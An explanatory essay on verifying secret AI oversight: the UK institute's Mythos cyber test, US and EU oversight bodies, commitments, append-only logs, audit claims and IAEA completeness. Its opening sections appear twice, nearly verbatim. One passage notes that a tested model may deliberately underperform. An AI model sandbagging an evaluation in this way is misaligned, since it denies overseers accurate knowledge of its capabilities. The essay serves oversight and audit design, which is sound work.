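# Checking secret AI oversight without seeing the secrets: tools, procedures and limits

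## What AI oversight bodies keep secret and what accountability requires

AI oversight bodies are national or international public authorities that supervise the developers of advanced AI and test what their systems can do. They learn much that they cannot publish. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon loses its value once anyone can download the test, and publishing it may also do harm. Publishing unpatched security flaws, intelligence or a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained system) raises much the same problems. The public therefore learns about most of this work through official assurances that a body ran a test and got a certain result. Outsiders can check some of these assurances without obtaining the secrets behind them. The methods come from cryptography, statistics, arms control and auditing, and most were developed for other purposes.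 They range from tamper-evident records to inspectors with security clearance. How much they can verify depends on what is secret and on what the body owes to whom.

In April 2026 the UK government published the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a short report on a model that the American developer Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole sequence, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

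This is fairly open for an official test report. The institute gives the number of runs, the budget per attempt (100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the model's failure on another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems. It also concedes that its networks had no active defenders and that the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not settle whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. The post does not include the simulated network, the model's instructions, the transcripts of the ten attempts or any identifier for the exact version tested. It refers readers to a separate paper that describes the network more fully, but a description is not enough to rerun the test. Most people could not get the model either, because Anthropic had offered it only to a group of American companies, according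 to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026).

Outsiders can still calculate how much the published figures show. On standard assumptions, three successes in ten attempts are consistent with any true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap that large in the newer one's favour would still occur nearly one time in five. But outsiders cannot establish from the figures that the ten attempts took place as described, or that there were only ten.

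This matters because people were relying on the institute to settle a dispute. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to judge whether it had by collecting all the public evidence it could find. Governments wanted independent verification, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute was well placed to provide it because it had early access to the model and had run the same kinds of test since 2023. People who doubt the developer can now consult the institute, but they have little more than its post for judging whether the institute is right.

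### What there is to hide

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, and they differ a lot from one kind of secret to another. They also expire at different times, and once one expires, an oversight body can often prove what it could not show earlier.

| Secret | Example | Harm that disclosure could do | When the harm fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test content | Questions, answer keys, simulated networks | Developers train on it, deliberately or not, and later scores mean little; some questions themselves teach dangerous methods | When the body retires the test, unless the content is hazardous in itself |
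| Model weights | The file that a developer lends for testing | Anyone with a copy can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | When freely available models catch up |
| Security flaws | A bug that a model found in common software | Attackers use it before the repair | Once most users have installed the repair |
| Inspection plans | Dates, sites, the records that inspectors will sample | The developer tidies up exactly what the inspectors will see | After the inspection |
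| Intelligence | Evidence about a foreign laboratory's training run | Exposure of the source or the method of collection | Sometimes not for decades |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, unreleased products | Rivals gain, and developers stop volunteering access | When the method becomes common knowledge |

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, listed developers' reasons for refusing access in its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023): security, legal exposure, trade secrets, privacy, competitiveness, cost and public relations. OpenMined calls all of these concerns legitimate. I think public relations differs from the rest, because an inspection should sometimes cause embarrassment. Oversight bodies are also tempted to use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. They can classify a botched test as well as a hazardous one, and outsiders can't tell which is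 which.

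## What AI oversight bodies keep secret and what accountability requires

AI oversight bodies are national or international public authorities that supervise the developers of advanced AI and test what their systems can do. They cannot publish much of what they learn. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon loses its value, and may itself do harm, once anyone can download it. Publishing unpatched security flaws, intelligence or a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained system) would cause similar problems. The public therefore learns about most of this work through official assurances that a test was run and gave a certain result. Outsiders can check some of these assurances without obtaining the secrets behind them. The methods range from tamper-evident records to inspectors with security clearance. They come from cryptography, statistics, arms control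 and auditing, and most were developed for other purposes. How much they can verify depends on exactly what is secret, and on what the body must account for and to whom.

In April 2026 the UK government published the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a short report on a model that the American developer Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole sequence, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

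This report is fairly open for an official test report. The institute gives the number of runs, the budget per attempt (100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a failure on another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems. It also concedes that its networks had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result does not settle whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. The post does not include the simulated network, the model's instructions, the transcripts of the ten attempts or any identifier for the exact version tested. It refers readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the network, but a description is not enough to repeat the test. Most people could not get the model either, since Anthropic had offered it only to a group of American companies, as ABC Color's *EE.UU.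 acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports.

Outsiders can still do arithmetic on the published figures. On standard assumptions, three successes in ten attempts are consistent with any true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap that large in the newer one's favour would still occur nearly one time in five. Arithmetic cannot establish that the ten attempts took place as described, or that there were only ten.

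This matters because people were relying on the institute to settle a dispute. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to judge the matter by collecting all the public evidence it could find. Governments wanted independent verification, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute was well placed to provide it because it had early access to the model and had run the same cyber tests since 2023. The public can now use the institute's findings to check Anthropic's claims, but has little besides the institute's own post with which to check those findings.

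### What there is to hide

The reasons for secrecy vary widely by kind of secret and expire at different times, so a body can often prove later what it could not show at first.

| Secret | Example | Harm that disclosure could do | When the harm fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test content | Questions, answer keys, simulated networks | Developers train on it, deliberately or not, and later scores mean little; some questions themselves teach dangerous methods | When the body retires the test, unless the content is hazardous in itself |
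| Model weights | The file that a developer lends for testing | Anyone with a copy can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | When freely available models catch up |
| Security flaws | A bug that a model found in common software | Attackers use it before the repair | Once most users have installed the repair |
| Inspection plans | Dates, sites, the records that inspectors will sample | The developer tidies up exactly what the inspectors will see | After the inspection |
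| Intelligence | Evidence about a foreign laboratory's training run | Exposure of the source or the method of collection | Sometimes not for decades |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, unreleased products | Rivals gain, and developers stop volunteering access | When the method becomes common knowledge |

Developers have a longer list of reasons for refusing access. The *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, lists security, legal exposure, trade secrets, privacy, competitiveness, cost and public relations, among others. OpenMined calls all of these legitimate. Public relations differs from the rest because an inspection sometimes ought to embarrass the developer. An oversight body is also tempted to hide what would embarrass it. It can classify a test because the details are hazardous or because the test was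 botched, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Three bodies and their duties

The UK institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. It has access to unreleased models because developers agree to provide it. No law obliges it to publish test results, so the Mythos post was voluntary. Anyone may request information from the department under the Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

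Its American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release.

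A presidential order of 2 June then called for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing power, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finished the framework in August and decided to show it only to participating companies, three sources told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Next Web describes its benchmarks as classified and its thresholds as undisclosed. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the reviewers apply or who the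 trusted partners are.

Secret rules are harder to defend than secret tests. Keeping a threshold secret could prevent developers from tuning their models to land just below it, but only if the developers don't know it. Axios's account suggests that the companies in the scheme see the details. If so, the secrecy hides the threshold from everyone except those best placed to game it.

The American centre has also become less open about its results, and it seems to have stopped publishing findings about American models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, slightly overstates the change when it says the centre has stopped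 publishing its research. NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that in October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel developers to give it access, while the British and American bodies have to ask. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require access through an interface or to source code. Since August 2026 it can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and public security,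 and it contains no general duty to publish what an evaluation finds. The British and American bodies don't have to publish their test results either.

### Accountable to whom

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much of the field now uses his definition. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliamentary committee, a court, an audit office or, more loosely, the press and the voters.

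Suppose a national authority called the Inspectorate supervises five AI developers and announces that a model from one of them gives no useful help with biological weapons. A parliamentary committee can summon the Inspectorate's director and cut the authority's budget, but the announcement alone gives it no basis for doing either. A university laboratory with the full transcripts could find a mistake in the claim but could not make anyone correct it. Technical tools for checking official claims give the committee evidence to judge, but they cannot create such a committee where none exists or make it act.

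Transparency means that information is available, so it differs from accountability, and each can exist without the other. A body could publish every log it keeps while nobody has standing to object. A closed committee with security clearances could hold the same body strictly to account while the public learns nothing, though political theorists disagree about when a democracy may settle for that. Trust is the willingness to accept a claim without checking it. Every oversight scheme requires some trust, and a well-designed one moves it to where it is easier to justify.

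Recent events at the American centre show why we need to name the forum. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that La Nación carried, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a plan to move three senior officials there, which a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. It could use more money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. In Bovens's terms, the White House has become a powerful forum for the centre, able to question it and dismiss people. Members of Congress, who started asking in August why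 the reports had stopped, are also a forum, but so far they have been less well informed.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers terms for describing how the less well-informed forum might learn enough to judge without receiving the secrets. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. Older practices with the same aim include the secret ballot, which gives the public the total and hides each vote, and the bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a bag without anyone reading the letters inside. OpenMined used a similar dog example before the Senate to argue that the danger in outside access lies mostly in "collateral information leakage", meaning what an investigator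 sees on the way to the answer.

Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to three problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives information controls it from then on. If Anthropic hands over Mythos's weights, no technical measure will bring them back. The bundling problem is that a fact is often convincing only alongside other facts. The transcripts that would prove three successful attacks would also teach the reader how to carry them out. Appointing a trusted third party to look at everything and report, which is roughly what the UK institute does, avoids both problems but creates the recursive oversight problem, because someone must then oversee the third party, which now has the information too. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds an edit problem. A recipient cannot tell whether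 the holder altered the information before passing it on, so the users of an audited model cannot know whether it is still the one the auditors saw.

The framework addresses these problems with five properties that a flow of information may need. The 2020 paper illustrates them with the example of a posted letter, and the Mythos test shows what each would require of an oversight body.

Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it, as the postal service carries a sealed envelope. In the test, Anthropic's weights and the institute's network were both secret, so each needed protection from the other party. If the institute runs the model on its own machines, it holds the weights, but if Anthropic runs it, Anthropic's staff could in principle see the secret test.

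Output privacy concerns what a recipient can work out from the result. In the letter example, it corresponds to leaving out the sensitive content. The result "3 of 10" is harmless in this respect. A list of the steps at which each attempt failed would be more informative to researchers, but also to anyone building a better attack.

Input verification gives assurance about where the inputs came from, like the signature at the foot of the letter. The post lacks this assurance. The April and May results concern two different checkpoints under one name, and an outsider cannot tie either result to a particular set of weights or confirm that the simulated network stayed the same in between.

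Output verification is assurance that the processing was correct. For Mythos, it would mean evidence that the institute ran the stated procedure, scored the results properly and counted every attempt. Without a full count, a body could run thirty attempts, report only the ten it preferred and mislead readers even if everything it said about those ten was true.

Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. Trask and colleagues compare it to a safe with a combination lock and, more usefully, to a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys. If the Journal's sources are right, the American pause in reporting is an example of a single key, because an instruction from above was enough to stop publication. A rule requiring publication after a fixed delay unless two separate authorities object would have been harder to suspend quietly.

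Bluemke and colleagues apply the framework to AI governance, mostly to cases where the developer holds the secrets. They borrow a breakdown by the researcher Irene Solaiman, who separates access to the model, the material needed to analyse its risks and the material needed to replicate it, so that an outside researcher can ask for only what a question requires. They also propose a registry of audited models that would let users of a deployed system check that its answers come from the version that passed the audit. For the Inspectorate, the same tools would have to let the public check the overseer, which holds other people's secrets as well as its own.

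The 2020 paper promises "a solution to the recursive enforcement problem" by letting small actors audit information they cannot access. If an auditor can run a fixed test on hidden data and verify that it ran correctly, the auditor does not become one more party who knows everything. But someone still picks the test and supplies the data, and if they supply the wrong file, the auditor gets a wrong answer with a proof that the computation was correct. OpenMined admitted in 2023 that the technology was not yet in wide use. Its main examples were projects that let outside researchers study recommendation systems at LinkedIn, Dailymotion and Twitter. It also conceded in a footnote that statistical masking works poorly for a platform with very few users, which is probably a problem for the Inspectorate too, since it has only five developers. Trask and colleagues also caution that the tools will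 enforce any information flow their designers choose, so one must ask who that flow is ideal for.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most of the technical proposals rely on three simple tools. The first is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called its digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common standard, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest, or to recover a file from its digest unless its contents can be guessed.

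A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The Inspectorate keeps a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid for that exact file. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true.

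A commitment fixes a document now for disclosure later. Suppose the Inspectorate finds on 1 March that a model completed a secret attack test in 3 of 10 attempts. It wants to wait until September, when the software companies concerned will have repaired the flaws, but it also wants to be able to show then that it has not touched up the figure. Publishing the digest of the words "3 of 10" would not do. There are only eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10, and anyone could hash all eleven and see which one matches. So the Inspectorate draws a long random string r, joins it to the message m, and publishes the digest

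c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". With 256 random bits in r there are about 10^77 possibilities to try, and c gives nothing away. In September the Inspectorate releases r and m, and anyone can recompute c and compare. It cannot produce a different score that fits, because that would mean finding a second input with the same digest.

A digest of a model's weights needs no added random string, because nobody could guess billions of numbers. If Anthropic had published a digest of the weights it supplied in April and another of those it supplied in May, readers could have confirmed that the two tests concerned different files. They would still have had to trust that the institute ran those files and no others. Verifying that requires further tools, such as secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that can sign a statement identifying the program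 running in them.

The Inspectorate could also cheat by publishing eleven commitments in March, one for each possible score, and opening only the one it prefers in September. Whichever it opened would pass the check. A commitment therefore binds its maker only if outsiders can see how many others the maker has published and what happened to them.

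## Turning an official assurance into claims that can be checked

Official assurances tend to combine several claims in one sentence. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, once denied that secrecy made it less accountable, citing "rigorous parliamentary and judicial oversight" and a legal framework that complies with the European Convention on Human Rights. In a June 2013 statement to the House of Commons, which the UK government published, the Foreign Secretary said that nobody could intercept the content of a person's communications in the UK without a warrant signed by a Secretary of State. He added that the law required warrants to be necessary, proportionate and carefully targeted, and that ministers judged them on that basis.

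Outsiders can't check an official assurance about intercepted calls as a single claim, because its parts need different evidence. A clerk with the files could establish whether a minister signed each warrant before the interception began. Two honest judges could read the same file and disagree about whether the warrant was proportionate. If someone intercepted calls without asking for a warrant, there may be no file to read.

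Financial auditors routinely break a vague assurance into claims they can test. Company managers claim that their accounts are "presented fairly", which is about as vague as "thorough and lawful". *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company audits in the US, divides that claim into five: the assets exist and the recorded transactions happened, the accounts include every transaction they should, the amounts are right, the company really has the rights and debts listed, and the accounts classify and describe everything properly. These claims need different tests. An auditor checks whether recorded sales happened by picking sales from the books and looking for the deliveries. To check whether the books include every sale, she has to start from another source, such as the warehouse's delivery notes, and look for each delivery in the books.

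### An invented inspectorate and its six claims

The Inspectorate of the earlier examples supervised five developers in one country. From here on it is an international body, still invented, that supervises 20 AI developers in 8 states. It makes 200 inspections a year, and last year it issued 12 orders to suspend a training run (the computation that produces a new model). Its annual report declares: "Our oversight is thorough and lawful." A reader could reasonably take that to mean six things:

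- **A.** Nobody has altered the Inspectorate's records.
- **B.** Every inspection followed a prior warrant and stayed within it.
- **C.** The Inspectorate issued 12 suspension orders.
- **D.** A named model scored below the danger line, the score at which the Inspectorate treats a model as dangerous, on a secret test.
- **E.** The Inspectorate left nothing out.
- **F.** Its decisions were sound and even-handed.

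Whoever designs the checks has to ask who might falsify each claim, who has evidence that the Inspectorate doesn't control, and what harm publishing the files would do.

| Claim | Who might falsify it | Who has independent evidence | What disclosure would harm | Tool that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Unaltered records | Staff covering up a mistake; an intruder | Outsiders who kept earlier digests; developers with their own copies of orders | Trade secrets and inspection plans | Append-only log, in which outsiders can detect later changes, countersigned by independent witnesses |
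| B. Prior warrant, scope respected | Inspectors who start early or search too widely; anyone who forges a warrant | Whoever issued the warrant; the developer, from its visitor and file-access logs | Current investigations, trade secrets | Commitments to warrants and inspection records, plus zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the two match and reveal nothing else |
| C. 12 suspension orders | Managers who want to look strict or lenient; officials who relabel an order as an agreed pause | Developers that received orders; their governments | The suspended developers' business; continuing inquiries | A count computed from the log and published exactly, as a range or with random noise |
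| D. Score below the line | A developer that submits a weaker model; Inspectorate staff under pressure to pass it | A second laboratory that reruns the test; the developer, though it has a stake in the result | The test's value; the security of the weights | Commitments to the model, test and line, then a rerun in a secure enclave |
| E. Nothing left out | Any of these people, especially an inspector and a developer acting together | Developers with signed receipts, whistleblowers, governments, suppliers of chips and electricity | Whistleblowers, intelligence sources, surprise inspections | No single tool: receipts, surprise checks and comparison with outside records |
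| F. Sound, even-handed decisions | Managers who favour one state's companies; governments that lean on them | Developers, about their own cases; reviewers who can compare cases | Almost every secret in the files | Reviewers with security clearance, appeal panels, courts |

Filling in the column on independent evidence usually takes the most work. *AS 1105* treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and it does not let auditors base a conclusion only on questioning staff. It also warns that more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality, so ten more statements from the Inspectorate's press office would add very little to the first.

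### Records and calculations

Claims A to D have something in common: a person with the right files could settle them by following fixed instructions. To check for alterations (A), she compares each record with the digest that the Inspectorate published when it made the record. For the warrants (B), let w be the time at which the Inspectorate obtained a warrant and s the time at which the inspection started. Let L be the set of files that the warrant lists and R the set that the inspectors opened. The claim is that for each of the 200 inspections

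w < s and R ⊆ L,

where ⊆ means that every file in R is also in L. To check the suspension orders (C), she counts log entries of one type. To check the score (D), she runs a fixed test on a fixed model and compares the result with a fixed number.

A computer can analyze secret files and give outsiders evidence that it followed its instructions correctly. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) describes zero-knowledge proofs as a way to show that an output came from a correct analysis of sensitive data.

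Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed such a scheme for electronic surveillance by American courts, where judges seal the orders and companies are often forbidden to mention them. Judges, investigators and companies would publish commitments to what they did. Investigators would prove that each request to a company matched a court order, and the courts would jointly compute totals. These steps roughly cover claims A, B and C. The designers assumed that investigators might cheat. They had in mind a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. But they assumed that judges would follow the procedure, so the value of a proof about warrants depends on who issues them. If the Inspectorate's own director issued them, she could sign 200 without reading them and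 the proofs would still work.

The figure of 12 suspension orders combines two claims, that there were at least 12 and that there were no more. The Inspectorate could establish the minimum by showing 12 orders to a reviewer. To rule out a thirteenth, it would need a complete log, so part of C depends on E. If all 20 developers published the number of orders they had received, the total should also be 12. Some technology companies already publish similar counts of surveillance requests, and Google counted 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016. But a company may have its own reasons to misreport, and Frankle and colleagues designed their scheme not to rely on those counts.

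*AS 1105* distinguishes recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out the procedure again. For the secret test, recalculating a score from stored answers would reveal a marking error, but someone would have to run the test again to catch invented answers. Even a rerun does not establish that the model is safe, since the model may have deliberately underperformed or the Inspectorate may have set the line in the wrong place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system and the organisation that runs it. Claim D needs only verification, and claim F includes whether the line is in the right place.

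### Why the records cannot show what is missing

Suppose two inspectorates have identical logs of 200 inspections, but one of them also made a 201st that it did not record. Any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both, however good the mathematics. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the log.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, ran into this problem in Iraq. Richard Hooper, who managed the reforms that followed, distinguishes in a bulletin article from the IAEA (2003) between whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Until the early 1990s, inspectors mostly visited declared sites and tacitly assumed that the original declaration was complete. Then the world learned of Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional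 Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information. Inspectors now compare a state's declaration with environmental samples, imports of sensitive equipment, commercial satellite images, technical publications and information from third parties.

The work still depends heavily on cooperation. South Africa cooperated throughout a long and difficult review, and the review succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first, then less and less as discrepancies came up, and in 2003 the agency still could not say whether North Korea's original declaration was complete.

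Completeness is harder to establish. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 61 that had the Additional Protocol in force, it could vouch only for the declared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the agency's board in June 2026, reports 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. The agency at least tells readers which of the two conclusions it has reached. The Inspectorate could do the same by stating, for each of its 8 states, whether it vouches only for its recorded inspections or also for the absence of unrecorded ones.

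Claim E concerns what the Inspectorate might hide from the public, whereas in the nuclear case the concern is what states might hide from the agency. The developers can therefore provide outside evidence. Suppose the Inspectorate made 210 inspections but logged only 200. An auditor who samples entries from the log will never find the 10 missing ones. If the developers' visitor records are complete and she instead draws 30 inspections from them at random, she has about a 79 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing from the log.

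The Inspectorate could also give the developer a signed receipt for every inspection. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) applies such receipts to website certificates, the files that let a browser recognise a genuine site. Public logs list these certificates, and the log's operator signs a promise to include each one. Someone who has the promise for a certificate missing from the log can prove the omission without revealing which certificate it is, and the proof takes about five seconds to generate. A developer could use the same method to show that an inspection was left out of a log without disclosing what the inspectors had examined.

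All of this assumes that the developer wants the omission to come out. A developer that an inspector has quietly let off will not disclose its receipt. Frankle and colleagues concede that their system cannot detect collusion between an agency and a company, which can post nothing or post false entries that agree with one another. They fall back on the judge who later sees the evidence in court and can ask for the missing paperwork. The Inspectorate may never bring a case to court, so it needs people outside both itself and the developer who can notice something wrong.

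Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to catch developers that withhold information from auditors, including accounts of how a company used its computing power, random samples of logs, and protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. They define four levels of audit and expect only the highest to catch relatively small hidden training runs. In January 2026 they thought that level was not yet feasible. Outsiders must therefore take more on trust for claim E than for any other claim that evidence could settle.

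### Where someone has to judge

Even complete and accurate files would not settle claim F, because experts can read the same file and disagree about whether a suspension was justified.

The number of suspension orders per state can give reason to suspect bias. Suppose one state has 5 of the 20 developers, and they received 6 of the 12 orders. If each order were equally likely to fall on any developer, that state would get six or more about one time in eighteen. But with eight states, the chance that at least one stands out this much by luck is higher. The companies there may also have run riskier experiments. To find out whether the orders were biased, someone has to compare those six files with similar cases in other states that ended without an order.

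The Inspectorate can still make F smaller by splitting off procedural questions, such as whether a developer got a hearing before its suspension, whether the decision cited a published criterion and whether any official had a financial interest. These are largely questions about records. Reviewers can then spend their time on whether the decision was a good one.

### Common design errors

A proof can easily establish something true but unimportant. Some cryptocurrency exchanges use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they hold certain reserves without revealing their accounts. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) points out that an exchange can move the assets immediately afterwards, so a valid proof does not show that it stays solvent. The Inspectorate would make the same mistake if it proved only that every warrant in its log had a valid signature. That proof would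 succeed even if the inspectors had obtained every warrant the day after the inspection. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake in audits of AI companies, which they call an abstraction error. Auditors assess the flagship product correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company, because it is running a riskier model elsewhere. A designer can guard against both mistakes by listing the misconduct that the scheme should catch and checking whether each item would make the proof fail.

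Other schemes leave the rule undefined. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* lists possible uses of zero-knowledge proofs, including checking that a company has paid its taxes properly and that a loan is not too risky. Tax law mostly defines proper payment, but somebody has to choose a formula for "too risky", and that choice matters more than the proof. "Stayed within the warrant" also needs a definition. If a warrant covers training records, inspectors and developers need to know before the inspection whether it also covers staff messages about training.

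The Inspectorate can publish such rules without exposing a case. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) argues that agencies can make their procedures for collecting data fully public while keeping the content of an investigation secret. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, address the harder case where the law itself is secret. According to Frankle and colleagues, Goldwasser and Park's method certifies that recorded actions are consistent with judicial decisions that the public cannot see. With a similar method, the Inspectorate could commit to a secret danger line before a test and later prove that the score fell below it, but the public still wouldn't know whether the line was at 5 percent or 95 percent.

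Designers also pick a tool before they know what they need to find out. Secure multiparty computation, for example, lets several parties calculate a joint total without showing one another their figures. It made sense for the American courts because the figures were spread among hundreds of judges, whose staffs should not see other courts' sealed cases. The Inspectorate already holds all 12 suspension orders, so using the technique to count them would not hide them from anyone. The technique would be useful if the 8 states issued orders separately and did not want to show them to one another.

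Bluemke and colleagues illustrate the bundling problem with a barman who needs to know only that a customer is old enough but also reads her name and address on her driving licence. Someone who first identifies the one fact he needs can look for a tool that proves it and discloses nothing more. A parliamentary committee asking about warrants needs to know whether all 200 inspections complied and, if not, how many failed and how. It can learn this without seeing the names of the sites or the contents of the files.

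## Keeping a record that cannot be quietly changed

To check that nobody has altered the Inspectorate's records (claim A), outsiders need a record that the Inspectorate can add to but cannot revise unnoticed. It also helps with part of claim E, that nothing is missing. The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Engineers built it after a 2011 break-in at the Dutch company DigiNotar.

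### The DigiNotar break-in

Companies called certificate authorities sign website certificates. A browser has a list of authorities, which once included DigiNotar, and generally accepts a certificate from any of them for any site in the world. Someone who gets into one authority's systems can therefore make a certificate for google.com that browsers will accept.

On 19 July 2011 DigiNotar discovered 128 false certificates during a routine check. It found another 129 the next day and revoked 75 more on 27 July, according to the *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the break-in. By the end of the month DigiNotar thought it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed a certificate covering Google's subdomains, which TahawulTech dates to 10 July. Someone posted the certificate publicly on 28 August, and DigiNotar revoked it the next day. Fox-IT later concluded that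 attackers had by then been using it for weeks against about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran, and had probably intercepted their Google traffic.

An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The company's own records were of little help after the break-in. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that someone had deleted parts of the server logs, and Fox-IT could not find the Google certificate's serial number in DigiNotar's system. Nobody could say how many other certificates the intruder had made without leaving a record.

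Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper, published a remedy in *Certificate Transparency* (2013) through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Engineers usually call the document RFC 6962. The plan was for browsers to eventually reject any certificate that was not in a public log. A forger would then have to publish the forgery, where the site's real owner could see it, or use a certificate that browsers would reject. The logs "do not themselves prevent misissue", as the document puts it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), or RFC 9162, formally replaced the specification, but log operators kept using the 2013 design for years.

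### How the proofs work

Whoever runs a public list can edit it. Outsiders could detect changes by keeping full copies and comparing them, but this is slow when a log has many millions of entries. Certificate Transparency uses a Merkle tree, which hashes a list into one 32-byte digest and allows short proofs about single entries.

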